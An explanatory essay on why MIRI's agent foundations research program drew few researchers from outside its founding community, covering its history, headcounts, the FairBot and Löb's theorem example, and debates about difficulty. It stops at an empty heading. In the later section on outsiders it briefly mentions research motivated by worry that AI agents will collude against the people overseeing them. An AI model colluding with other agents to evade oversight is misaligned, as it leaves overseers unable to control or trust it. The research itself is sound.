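# Why agent foundations recruited few researchers outside its founding community

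## What is agent foundations, and who started it?

Agent foundations is a research program that seeks a mathematical theory of what it takes for something to hold beliefs, have goals and choose actions, and of how such an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. The program began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, as groundwork for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Open Philanthropy, the largest early funder of AI safety research, credited MIRI with writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. Agent foundations helped start what has become a fast-growing field, but it is now a small part of that field, and few researchers from outside MIRI's circle ever took it up.

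*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave the program its name and its first list of problems. Soares and Fallenstein, who both worked at MIRI, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they saw three challenges in building one. Its makers must get it to reliably pursue whatever goals they give it, state beneficial goals precisely enough to hand over, and, because they will make mistakes, ensure that it helps them correct it. The first challenge raised most of the questions that they thought researchers could start on immediately. MIRI called this part highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and it is the core of agent foundations.

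Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, explained in MIRI's 2018 update that the aim of solving these problems was "deconfusion", or making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." The solutions would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system. His example was infinity. At ten, he could not make sense of 8 plus infinity still being infinity, or say what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were in the same position. By twenty he could, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that a student can simply learn.

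People in the field often describe agent foundations, and sometimes alignment as a whole, as preparadigmatic. The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and applies to a field whose members do not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards for judging work. Soares's account fits that definition, since he wrote that MIRI was still "confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem." For instance, some of the dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, and not only about a board as Go and chess programs do, but he could not say what "reasoning about the real world" means. It cannot require correct physics, since ancient humans reasoned well enough without it.

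### Four problem areas

*My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (Dewey, 2017) sorts HRAD into four areas. Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, and his outline is plainer than most of MIRI's own.

Epistemology, in this setting, is the theory of how a reasoner should form beliefs about the world. It starts from a scheme that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor receives one bit at a time from its environment and must guess the next. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight, roughly 2⁻ⁿ for a program n bits long. This predictor only watches its environment from outside, but a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world. A computer that forecasts the temperature of its own room, for example, has to allow for the heat of its own processor,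 which depends on how long it spends on the forecast. The problem is to find what should replace Solomonoff's scheme for a reasoner in that position.

Soares and Fallenstein added a related puzzle about goals. Suppose a system's makers want it to produce diamond, which they define as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system's model of the world is quantum-mechanical, something has to determine which patterns in that model count as atoms, and it is not obvious what.

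Decision theory asks which choice is rational. Suppose two players in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so the standard advice is to defect. But if the players are two copies of one program, they will choose alike, so both get 1 point by defecting when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that a choice brings about, still recommends defecting. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that handles copies and accurate predictors sensibly, and that does not make an agent profitable to threaten. They developed several candidates, including functional decision theory.

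Logical uncertainty concerns facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but not in practice. One example is whether the digit of pi in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place is a 7. The answer follows from what the reasoner already knows, but no computer could finish the calculation. One in ten seems the sensible probability, but ordinary probability theory cannot give that answer. It assumes the reasoner has already drawn all the consequences of its beliefs, so every provable statement has a probability of 1 and every refutable one has a probability of 0. MIRI's best-known result in this area is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Soares described it as a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, but far from a full answer.

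MIRI calls reasoning about stronger agents "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A programmer can be sure that a chess program will beat her without being able to predict its moves; if she could predict them all, she could play as well as the program does. Similarly, an AI system that designs a more capable successor cannot simulate it in detail, so it needs some other reason to expect the successor to keep the goals it was built with. Abram Demski, who worked on this for years at MIRI, put the broader question as "when can one intelligence trust another?" in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), and pointed out that it also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI.

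Dewey saw the eventual goal as a single complete description, ignoring efficiency, of a system that reasons and makes decisions in pursuit of some goal in the world. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from and acts on any computable environment, already suggested what such a description might look like. But like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI has the flaw of being separate from its environment. By 2018 MIRI had grouped most of these problems under the name "embedded agency," the study of agents that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may contain parts with conflicting goals.

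### MIRI's case for the work

MIRI's leaders believed that without significant progress on many of these problems, advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe. Dewey had many conversations with them about why, and often came away without a crisp argument. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions, found that these neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded them, and settled on a simpler one:

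1. Advanced AI systems will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. If designers have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, they do not know what they are doing and will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

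So designers should first understand deeply what they are doing, starting with a description of good reasoning. This argument is based on the value of basic understanding against dangers that nobody has thought of yet, not on any particular failure. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, which has often proved useful in ways that no one could have forecast.

Soares and Fallenstein used a 2002 experiment to illustrate why testing alone would not be enough. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm's solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a system more capable than its designers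 could find far stranger shortcuts, and that passing tests alone would give the designers no reason to expect otherwise.

Soares and Fallenstein took their model of the missing theory from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can run the full search, but practical chess programs grew out of the idea. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They admitted that application has often come before theory, but claimed that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

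Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they lack a description of what it is doing that gives them confidence in it. But he doubted whether a theory of ideal reasoning would describe the systems that engineers actually build. This was the main disagreement, and someone could believe that understanding AI systems is essential while thinking that MIRI was looking for that understanding in the wrong place.

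Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought were tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to hand over to machines, and "uncrowded." They considered program verification, the mathematical checking of software, crucial, but left it out mainly because an active community already worked on it. Agent foundations had few researchers at the start partly because its founders looked for problems that few people were working on.

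### The founding community

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins and has been its best-known thinker since. Soares led it during most of its work on agent foundations. In 2009 Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, an online forum devoted to clear thinking. Most agent foundations work has appeared there or on the linked Alignment Forum. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute focused mainly on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, including the "rationality community" that gathered around LessWrong. The agenda already had a sympathetic readership when it came out in 2014.

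That readership overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the resources available. Open Philanthropy was part of the same community. In 2016 its staff described MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and outside mainstream academia, and said that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to their decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to fund work on it. MIRI also gave substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and whose president, Anna Salamon, sat on MIRI's board. Commenting on the announcement of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave shared history as one reason for posting it on the effective altruists' forum.

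MIRI's researchers also shared a taste, which Soares described as a wish to get the foundations of the universe right. He said many of them came from physics, often fundamental physics, and that the programmers tended to like type theory, formal logic or probability theory.

### From 2000 to 2026

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called "the Friendly AI problem."
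- **2013:** The institute took the name MIRI and made technical research its main work.
- **2014:** Soares and Fallenstein published the agent foundations agenda.
- **May 2016:** MIRI announced a second agenda, on making safe systems that descend from present-day machine learning, to run beside the original.
- **2018:** Soares described a new, engineering-heavy line of research, which MIRI had begun the year before, and announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal by default. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. In December 2020 he reported that the push had "largely failed."
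- **2023 to January 2024:** MIRI made policy and communications its top priority, having lost most of its hope that technical work would succeed in time. It shifted its strategy during 2023, and MIRI published the change on 5 January 2024.
- **June 2024:** The agent foundations team left MIRI.

The team left at the end of that month, according to MIRI (2024). MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial umbrella before deciding to part ways. MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Demski put it more bluntly, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. A little over a month after losing his job, he had secured no funding and had opened a page for small monthly donations, but he planned to continue the same research. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment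 work at the end of 2025.

Part of the old team came back together in 2026. Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat formed a group with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni, which Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The group plans to work "in the spirit of" the MIRI team, on questions such as what concepts are, when trust is warranted, and what better foundations for game theory would look like. Its host, Resolution, is a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched that June, under the name Sequent, to pursue theory and experiment together. Agent foundations is one of its many topics. Resolution has a $160 million grant for all its work from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), with $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient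 Giving*. Gillen said the team would soon recruit more experienced researchers, and later hire interns and junior researchers.

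## How few researchers joined, and what needs explaining?

The agent foundations team at Resolution has five members, three of whom came from MIRI. No agent foundations group outside MIRI has been much larger.

### Headcounts since 2016

MIRI was always the main employer of agent foundations researchers, and in 2016 its hopes for growth were modest. It was running on about $2 million a year, and Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending additional time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for MIRI's target of 13 to 17 researchers (9 core and 4 to 8 supporting), plus staff for operations, fundraising and security. Some of the researchers would presumably have worked on MIRI's newer machine learning agenda. MIRI planned to spend any further money on prizes for open technical questions rather than on more staff.

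Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire 4 to 6 more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 instead.

The work MIRI submitted for that decision gives some idea of who was doing the research. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, and the four it had written up had seven authors: Benya Fallenstein, Ramana Kumar, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. This is not a full staff list, since Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor newer people, but most of the research staff were fairly recent hires anyway.

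*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post that tries to list every AI safety organization, puts four under agent foundations. MIRI had 10 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time people count as one) until its technical work closed in 2024. The other three were still active in September 2025, with 8 FTEs in total: 5 at Dovetail Research, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal. The post's author found organizations with Google and an AI research tool and estimated the numbers from their websites, so these are informed guesses.

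The count leaves out independent researchers such as Demski and Garrabrant, an omission that matters more for agent foundations than for most areas. It also leaves out John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on how different minds come to use the same concepts.

Iliad planned for about 35 people at its third Agent Foundations conference, a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. People had to apply, so 35 is the size the organizers wanted, not a measure of interest. It is still several times the number of full-time researchers, so the program seems to have a wider circle of students, part-timers and academics in neighboring subjects.

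A second, much smaller number comes from a comment on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a forum post from early 2022. The commenter had just been to EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, where a session on AI safety had about 12 tables, each with its own topic. Almost all were full, but the agent foundations table had two people. This is one person's memory of one session, and the commenter was a supporter of the program who was complaining about its neglect. But EA Global draws from the community that MIRI belonged to, so agent foundations was struggling to attract insiders too.

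### The field around it

The technical AI safety workforce roughly doubled from about 300 FTEs in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Growth was slow from 2010 to 2020 and then fast, and an exponential curve with 21% annual growth fits the whole period best. At that rate, the total would be about 750 by late 2026.

The analysis can also be used to estimate how the share of agent foundations changed. The table below gives totals for the organizations that existed in each year.

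| Year | Agent foundations FTEs | All technical AI safety FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 56 | 18% |
| 2016 | 10 | 108 | 9% |
| 2023 | 18 | about 540 | 3% |
| 2025 | 8 | 620 | 1% |

The early rows are rough because the analysis uses a single headcount for each organization across all years. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2014, which is surely too many, and 10 at MIRI throughout. The 2023 and 2025 totals also include Apart Research twice. These errors don't change the general picture. The number of agent foundations researchers went from about 10 to perhaps 18 and back to 8, while the wider field grew roughly tenfold.

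The real share in 2025 was probably lower still, because the analysis misses many people outside agent foundations. It includes only 85 technical researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on one approach alone, adjusting a trained model by giving feedback on its output. A commenter on the field growth analysis, who works on technical safety in academia, also said that plenty of safety research happens in places that do not call themselves safety organizations.

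How many safety staff the companies employ depends on what counts as safety work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. OpenAI's Safety Systems team alone had about 80 people in 2024, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, but many of them worked on preventing bad language and copyright violations. Agent foundations is tiny by comparison, whichever figure is used.

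Counts of papers show the same boom. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of whether safety research addresses racism, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300. Almost all agent foundations work appears on forums, so this count excludes it. But 94% of the safety papers relied on scores that a computer can calculate, which suggests that most of the growth was in experimental work on models.

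### What counts as agent foundations?

The annual reviews are useful here because they sort work by research agenda rather than employer. The 2025 edition also drew on a review of every Alignment Forum post, so it should be better than a count of conference papers at finding this kind of research. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. According to its *Methodology* page, the increase reflects both growth in the field, at around 20% a year, and a more thorough search.

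The 2025 review lists 10 outputs under agent foundations, or a little over 1% of the links. But it has separate entries for several things that most people in the field would include:

- "Tiling agents", on trust in successor systems, has 4 outputs.
- Natural abstractions, the theory of shared concepts that Wentworth works on, has 10.
- The learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems, has 6.

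These bring the total to 30, or about 4%. Adding corrigibility (how to build an agent that accepts correction) brings it to 49, and the whole theory section has 65, about 8%. For comparison, one technique for breaking a neural network's internal activity into readable parts has 44.

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they may well have missed some agent foundations research that never became a finished post. I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

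Headcounts by agenda also depend on which work is included. In 2024 the reviewers estimated 3 FTEs on Kosoy's agenda, 2 in Alex Altair's group (now Dovetail), 0.5 on formalizing the boundaries between agents, and 1 to 10 each on natural abstractions and on a plan for giving an AI system a fully mathematical goal. These add up to about 8 to 26 FTEs. Including formal work on corrigibility and on what optimization is raises the upper end to about 46. Some people appear under more than one agenda, so the true totals are lower.

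Academics who study the same subjects under other names are the hardest to classify. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, runs a lab on game theory for AI systems. Its 2024 work includes a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, puzzles about accurate predictors that MIRI also studied. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the lab under "multi-agent alignment" with 8 FTEs. Counting the lab as agent foundations would double that field's 2025 headcount.

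There are many more such people. The commenter who described the empty table also listed academic work on Solomonoff induction, decision theory, causal inference and alternatives to standard probability theory. Mathematicians had their own name, Chu spaces, for a structure that MIRI's researchers called Cartesian frames and used to describe an agent's choices. So people outside MIRI's circle did care about these questions, but few of them took up MIRI's version, and that needs explaining.

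### Who counts as an outsider?

Outsiders are better defined by where they first met the problems than by whether they worked for MIRI. Insiders met the problems through LessWrong, effective altruism or MIRI, while outsiders came to them from unrelated careers. If an outsider were anyone who never worked for MIRI, the program did attract some, including Wentworth. But he is a prominent writer on LessWrong, the founders' own forum, and has published mainly there, so it would be odd to place him outside their community.

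Applied to a few people, the test gives roughly this:

- **LessWrong readers.** Soares was a software engineer at Google when he began reading LessWrong. He then attended a MIRI workshop and joined the staff in 2014, so he also belongs in the next group. Wentworth is the clearest case of someone who came through the forum and stayed independent.
- **People who came through MIRI or an allied program.** Altair wrote a working paper on decision theory for MIRI in 2013, long before starting Dovetail. Another commenter on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* had worked under Demski in a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.
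- **Academics.** Kumar was a specialist in machine-checked proof, and his paper with Fallenstein used a proof-checking system called HOL. Conitzer already had a career in game theory. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on getting AI systems to accept being shut down, is harder to place, because he did much of this work at an Oxford institute with close ties to effective altruism.

These examples are not a survey, but the organizations show a similar pattern. Of the eight people at agent foundations groups in 2025, seven were at CORAL or Dovetail. Kosoy leads CORAL, and MIRI had already presented her work as some of its best in 2016. Altair leads Dovetail. The clearest outsiders, such as Conitzer, mostly worked alongside the program without joining it.

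### What an explanation has to cover

The first of four things to explain is the small absolute number of researchers who joined. Almost every theory predicts this, so it is weak evidence for any particular one. Some people also think the number should be small. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* says the field "probably should be a niche area", even though its author was trying to enter it.

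The falling share is more informative, but the share fell both because agent foundations failed to grow and because the rest of the field grew quickly. A cause that affected only the rest of the field, such as new jobs at AI companies, could explain that quick growth without explaining why agent foundations, which had 10 researchers in 2016, did not have 50 by 2023.

Timing is probably the best way to tell the explanations apart. The program was small from 2014 to 2020, before the boom in safety research, so a cause that began in 2018 or 2020 cannot explain why it was small before then. The program gained two small groups in 2022 and 2023, during the boom, and then lost its main employer in 2024.

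Finally, recruits had mostly studied mathematics, physics or computer science, and they had heard about the problems in a narrow range of ways. The difficulty of the mathematics could explain what they had studied, but not how they heard about the problems, since many good mathematicians have never read LessWrong.

The table sets out what each candidate explanation predicts if it was the main cause.

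| Explanation | Small number | Falling share | Timing | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the work | Small at every date | Only if other safety work is easier to enter | No sudden change | Strong mathematicians and philosophers from any community |
| Unclear problems | Small, with many interested people unable to start | Yes, once other areas offer clearer problems | Small from the start | People who could learn from insiders in person |
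| Strict hiring bar | Small at MIRI, larger elsewhere | Yes, while other employers expand | Independent groups grow whatever MIRI does | People whom MIRI's staff already knew |
| Publication habits | Few recruits from universities | Yes, as other safety work reaches conferences | A further drop after MIRI's 2018 move to secrecy | Forum readers |
| Outside experts' doubts | Few senior researchers and limited funding | Yes, as established researchers enter the field | Small from the start, with no recovery after the 2016 reviews | People who give outside experts little weight |
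| Insularity and deference | Small, with few newcomers who disagree with the founders | Yes, as safety research spreads beyond the founding community | Small from the start | LessWrong and effective altruism |
| Pull of empirical work | No prediction before the boom | Yes, steeply | A change from about 2020 | Insiders drift away as well as outsiders |

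## How much mathematics and philosophy does the work demand?

The early agent foundations papers relied heavily on mathematical logic. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a primer by Patrick LaVictoire on why so many MIRI papers cited a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. LaVictoire's short answer was that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. Few machine learning researchers had studied this kind of logic, so it may well have put them off.

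### Two programs that read each other's code

The example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Under causal decision theory, even two copies of the same program should defect. The players in this version are also programs, but they need not be copies. They play once, and each receives the other's source code before choosing.

A simple program can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without being exploitable. CliqueBot does this by cooperating only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, but it defects even against a CliqueBot written in another programming language. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does, whatever the opponent's code looks like.

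FairBot is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel's method of encoding programs and proofs as numbers turns a claim about what a program will do into a claim of arithmetic.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet because of Löb's theorem, but this is hard to guess. Each needs a proof about the other, whose choice depends on a proof about the first, so it seems the search should go in circles and fail. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that most computer science graduate students guess that such programs will defect, even after a few minutes of thought and discussion.

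Write □P for "there is a proof of P in Peano Arithmetic". Since □P is itself a statement of arithmetic, it can appear inside a proof. The theorem is:

**If Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano Arithmetic proves P.**

By Löb's theorem, a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising because □P → P only expresses trust in the system's proofs, so one might expect it to be provable for every P. When P is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

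Now let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates". The first FairBot cooperates exactly when B is provable, and the second exactly when A is provable. Barasz and colleagues reasoned as follows, and every step is provable in Peano Arithmetic:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. This follows from the programs' code. If a proof of B exists, the first FairBot will find it and cooperate, and the same goes for A and the second.
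2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both programs cooperate contains a proof that each one does.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 3 and 2.
5. A and B. Step 4 has the form □P → P, where P is "A and B", so Löb's theorem applies.

So a proof exists that both FairBots cooperate, each search finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and both cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being the same, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. Vladimir Slepnev had proved the result earlier in an unpublished draft.

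Löb's theorem has a short proof too, although it uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, then so is "if S is provable, then P". "S is provable" is also provable, since one can check the proof of S, and the two together give a proof of P. So □S → □P, where □ means "is provable". The theorem assumes □P → P, which gives □S → P. That is equivalent to S, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, P follows from □S → P.

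Critch, Dennis and Russell also considered a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than FairBot, because the same argument now produces a proof of defection.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved, for a specific proof system, a problem that had been open for four years, and the solution takes only a paragraph to explain. The problem was what happens when FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, meets a program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, when there is a limit on how long the proofs can be. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the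 swapped statement, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

### What a newcomer needed to know

The example draws on four subjects that people usually learn in different departments.

| Subject | Where it comes in | Who usually learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Provability logic | The rules for □, and Löb's theorem | Logicians and some philosophers |
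| Program self-reference | Writing a program whose code refers to itself, as FairBot's does | Logicians and theoretical computer scientists |
| Game theory | The prisoner's dilemma, and treating the choice of program as a game | Economists and some computer scientists |
| Decision theory | Judging which program a rational player should choose | Philosophers and economists |

Machine learning researchers mostly learn calculus, linear algebra, statistics and programming, so few of them would have known the first two subjects. Provability logic also takes some preparation. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2019) starts with first-order languages and proof theory, then covers Peano Arithmetic and the theory of computation. In its research guide, MIRI recommended some computation, logic and probability theory for all its research areas, and called set theory a great place to begin. It told readers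 to skip any textbook they disliked, but this was still a lot of reading for someone whose skills were already in demand elsewhere.

The logic mattered to MIRI beyond this game. Suppose an AI system will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. One way to prove this would be to show that any action the successor proves to be good is good. This is □P → P again, and by Löb's theorem, if both systems use the same axioms, the first can prove it only for actions it could already prove to be good. That limit is an obstacle to the kind of trust that Vingean reflection is about.

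Later steps are harder than the first. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues considered a serious flaw because FairBot could have gained by defecting. To fix it, they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot meets this condition because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, finds none, and defects. But Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that this search fails, because if its axioms were inconsistent they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore needs a stronger system for this check, Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

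The work also demands philosophy. No theorem can settle whether a good player should exploit a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues looked for a meaningful sense in which one program of this kind could be the best, and ran into obstacles with each natural definition they tried. Their wider subject was an old dispute about whether two rational players who know that they think alike should cooperate, as the writer Douglas Hofstadter had argued. A newcomer could follow every line of the proofs without understanding why anyone would want this theorem.

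The proofs are not especially hard for a mathematician. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, covers FairBot and Löb's theorem in about a page. Levine calls the FairBot proof a simple application of the theorem, though he found the result "deeply surprising". Someone with a mathematics degree could probably learn the background in a few months. The mathematics was a serious obstacle for a typical machine learning researcher. It was a much smaller one for logicians, but few of them joined either.

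### Altair's argument that mathematical skill is not enough

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, thinks many people do not "get" agent foundations partly because it resembles science and mathematics but differs from both. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes scientists as looking for theories that explain observations and testing them by their predictions, and mathematicians as deriving theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Agent foundations researchers want to understand agents, which are real, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. They are also still working out which mathematical objects to study.

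FairBot shows why choosing a formal model is difficult. Before anyone could prove anything about FairBot, someone had to decide that a program searching for proofs was a useful model of an agent that understands its opponent. A mathematics degree doesn't teach people to make that decision, and an experiment would not obviously help.

Altair doubts that experiments could help at this stage. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and building them to experiment on would be too dangerous. He does not think existing AI models display what he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents from ordinary life but lack understanding. So his work consists of studying mathematics, thinking hard and looking for theorems he can prove.

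Altair compares agent foundations to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing helped found with a paper in 1936. He doubts that Turing needed experiments to resolve any issue in that paper, and points out that people invented fully general programming languages before they built fully general computers. But he does not think pure thought is enough, because Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation when nothing in his life would have pointed him to the right concepts. If Altair is right, a good agent foundations researcher needs mathematical skill and a sense of which concepts matter. He says this makes it a harder type of research, though he considers it necessary.

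The comparison with Turing is weaker than it looks. A commenter replied that Turing designed his theory to solve a precise problem posed by the mathematician David Hilbert, and that practical computing came later. Altair said he was not very confident about the history. If the commenter is right, Turing started with a clear question that someone else had written down, which newcomers to agent foundations often lack.

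The best objection is that Altair assumes agency will turn out to be like computation. A reply under Altair's post, from a self-described outsider to AI safety, argued that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical definition. People remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Humans and current AI models both behave somewhat like agents, so a theory of agency ought to apply to them, and researchers can test it on them now. The commenter asked why a theory that applies to neither would apply to the first really powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy.

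A more sympathetic reader thought agency might belong with complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to learn much of the rest by observation and simulation. The program needs mathematicians with unusually good judgment if agency is like computation, but it also needs people used to learning from messy data if agency is like a complex system. In that case, the founders' preference for logic and physics may have led them to look for the wrong recruits.

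Altair answered that his critic had taken him too literally. He had used "experiments" to mean things like training a neural network, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little more than three years, he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, so he had nothing to test, and he would not be surprised if developing one took a few more years. But he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This reasonably answers the charge that he ignores reality, but it does not settle whether mathematics is the right way to begin.

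Another commenter offered evidence in favor, though he called it very loose. He had predicted that language models could approximate Solomonoff's scheme, which gives shorter programs more weight, without extra training for the task, and an experiment apparently supported his prediction.

The work may also require an unusual temperament. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum thread from September 2026, a commenter who had been "out of the game" for a couple of years wrote that, in his experience, people rarely keep a hard question open for years while making steady progress on it. He also doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. He acknowledged that he might be deluded.

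A second commenter there gave an example of the philosophical work required. Some decision theories require an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, such as "this program outputs 1" when it always outputs 0. No possible situation fits that description, so researchers must work out what properties a sensible answer would have before they have a mathematical problem to solve.

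### Is difficulty enough to keep people out?

Difficulty does not usually stop a subject from recruiting. A commenter on Altair's post criticized agent foundations by comparing it to string theory, which is also very hard to test by experiment. But string theory has attracted many more researchers for decades, and its mathematics is at least as demanding. String theory also has university courses, doctoral supervisors and academic posts, which agent foundations mostly lacked.

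AI safety has similar cases. Levine also invites mathematicians to work on the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of learning, which draws on algebraic geometry. A mathematician leaving a postdoctoral job for AI safety reported in the September 2026 thread that Resolution's Learning Theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. This is one person's account of one team, but it suggests that difficult mathematics can attract people to safety research when there are jobs to apply for.

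At least one prominent contributor was won over by the outlook of agent foundations without first specializing in its mathematics. Richard Ngo trained in computer science and philosophy and worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Altair names him among the people doing agent foundations, alongside Garrabrant, Demski and Wentworth. Ngo was once skeptical that intelligence would have a simple theory like those of physics. He wrote in the same discussion that he had changed his position dramatically, and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

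Outsiders have learned the FairBot mathematics when they had a use for it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper about AI agents working on shared tasks, derives the FairBot result in an appendix. Duclaux and colleagues, who work at ETH Zürich, Oxford and several other institutions, took up the same programs because they worry that AI agents will collude against the people overseeing them. These researchers did not need to adopt MIRI's wider views to use one of its results. They cited it and continued their own work, as academics in neighboring fields usually did.

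The mathematics probably excluded many people trained in machine learning, which alone would have made agent foundations smaller than experimental safety work. But it does not explain why so few people who already knew the mathematics joined. Altair's harder requirement, a sense of which concepts are worth formalizing, is a more plausible explanation, since logicians do not automatically have it.

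### Have AI systems lowered the barrier?

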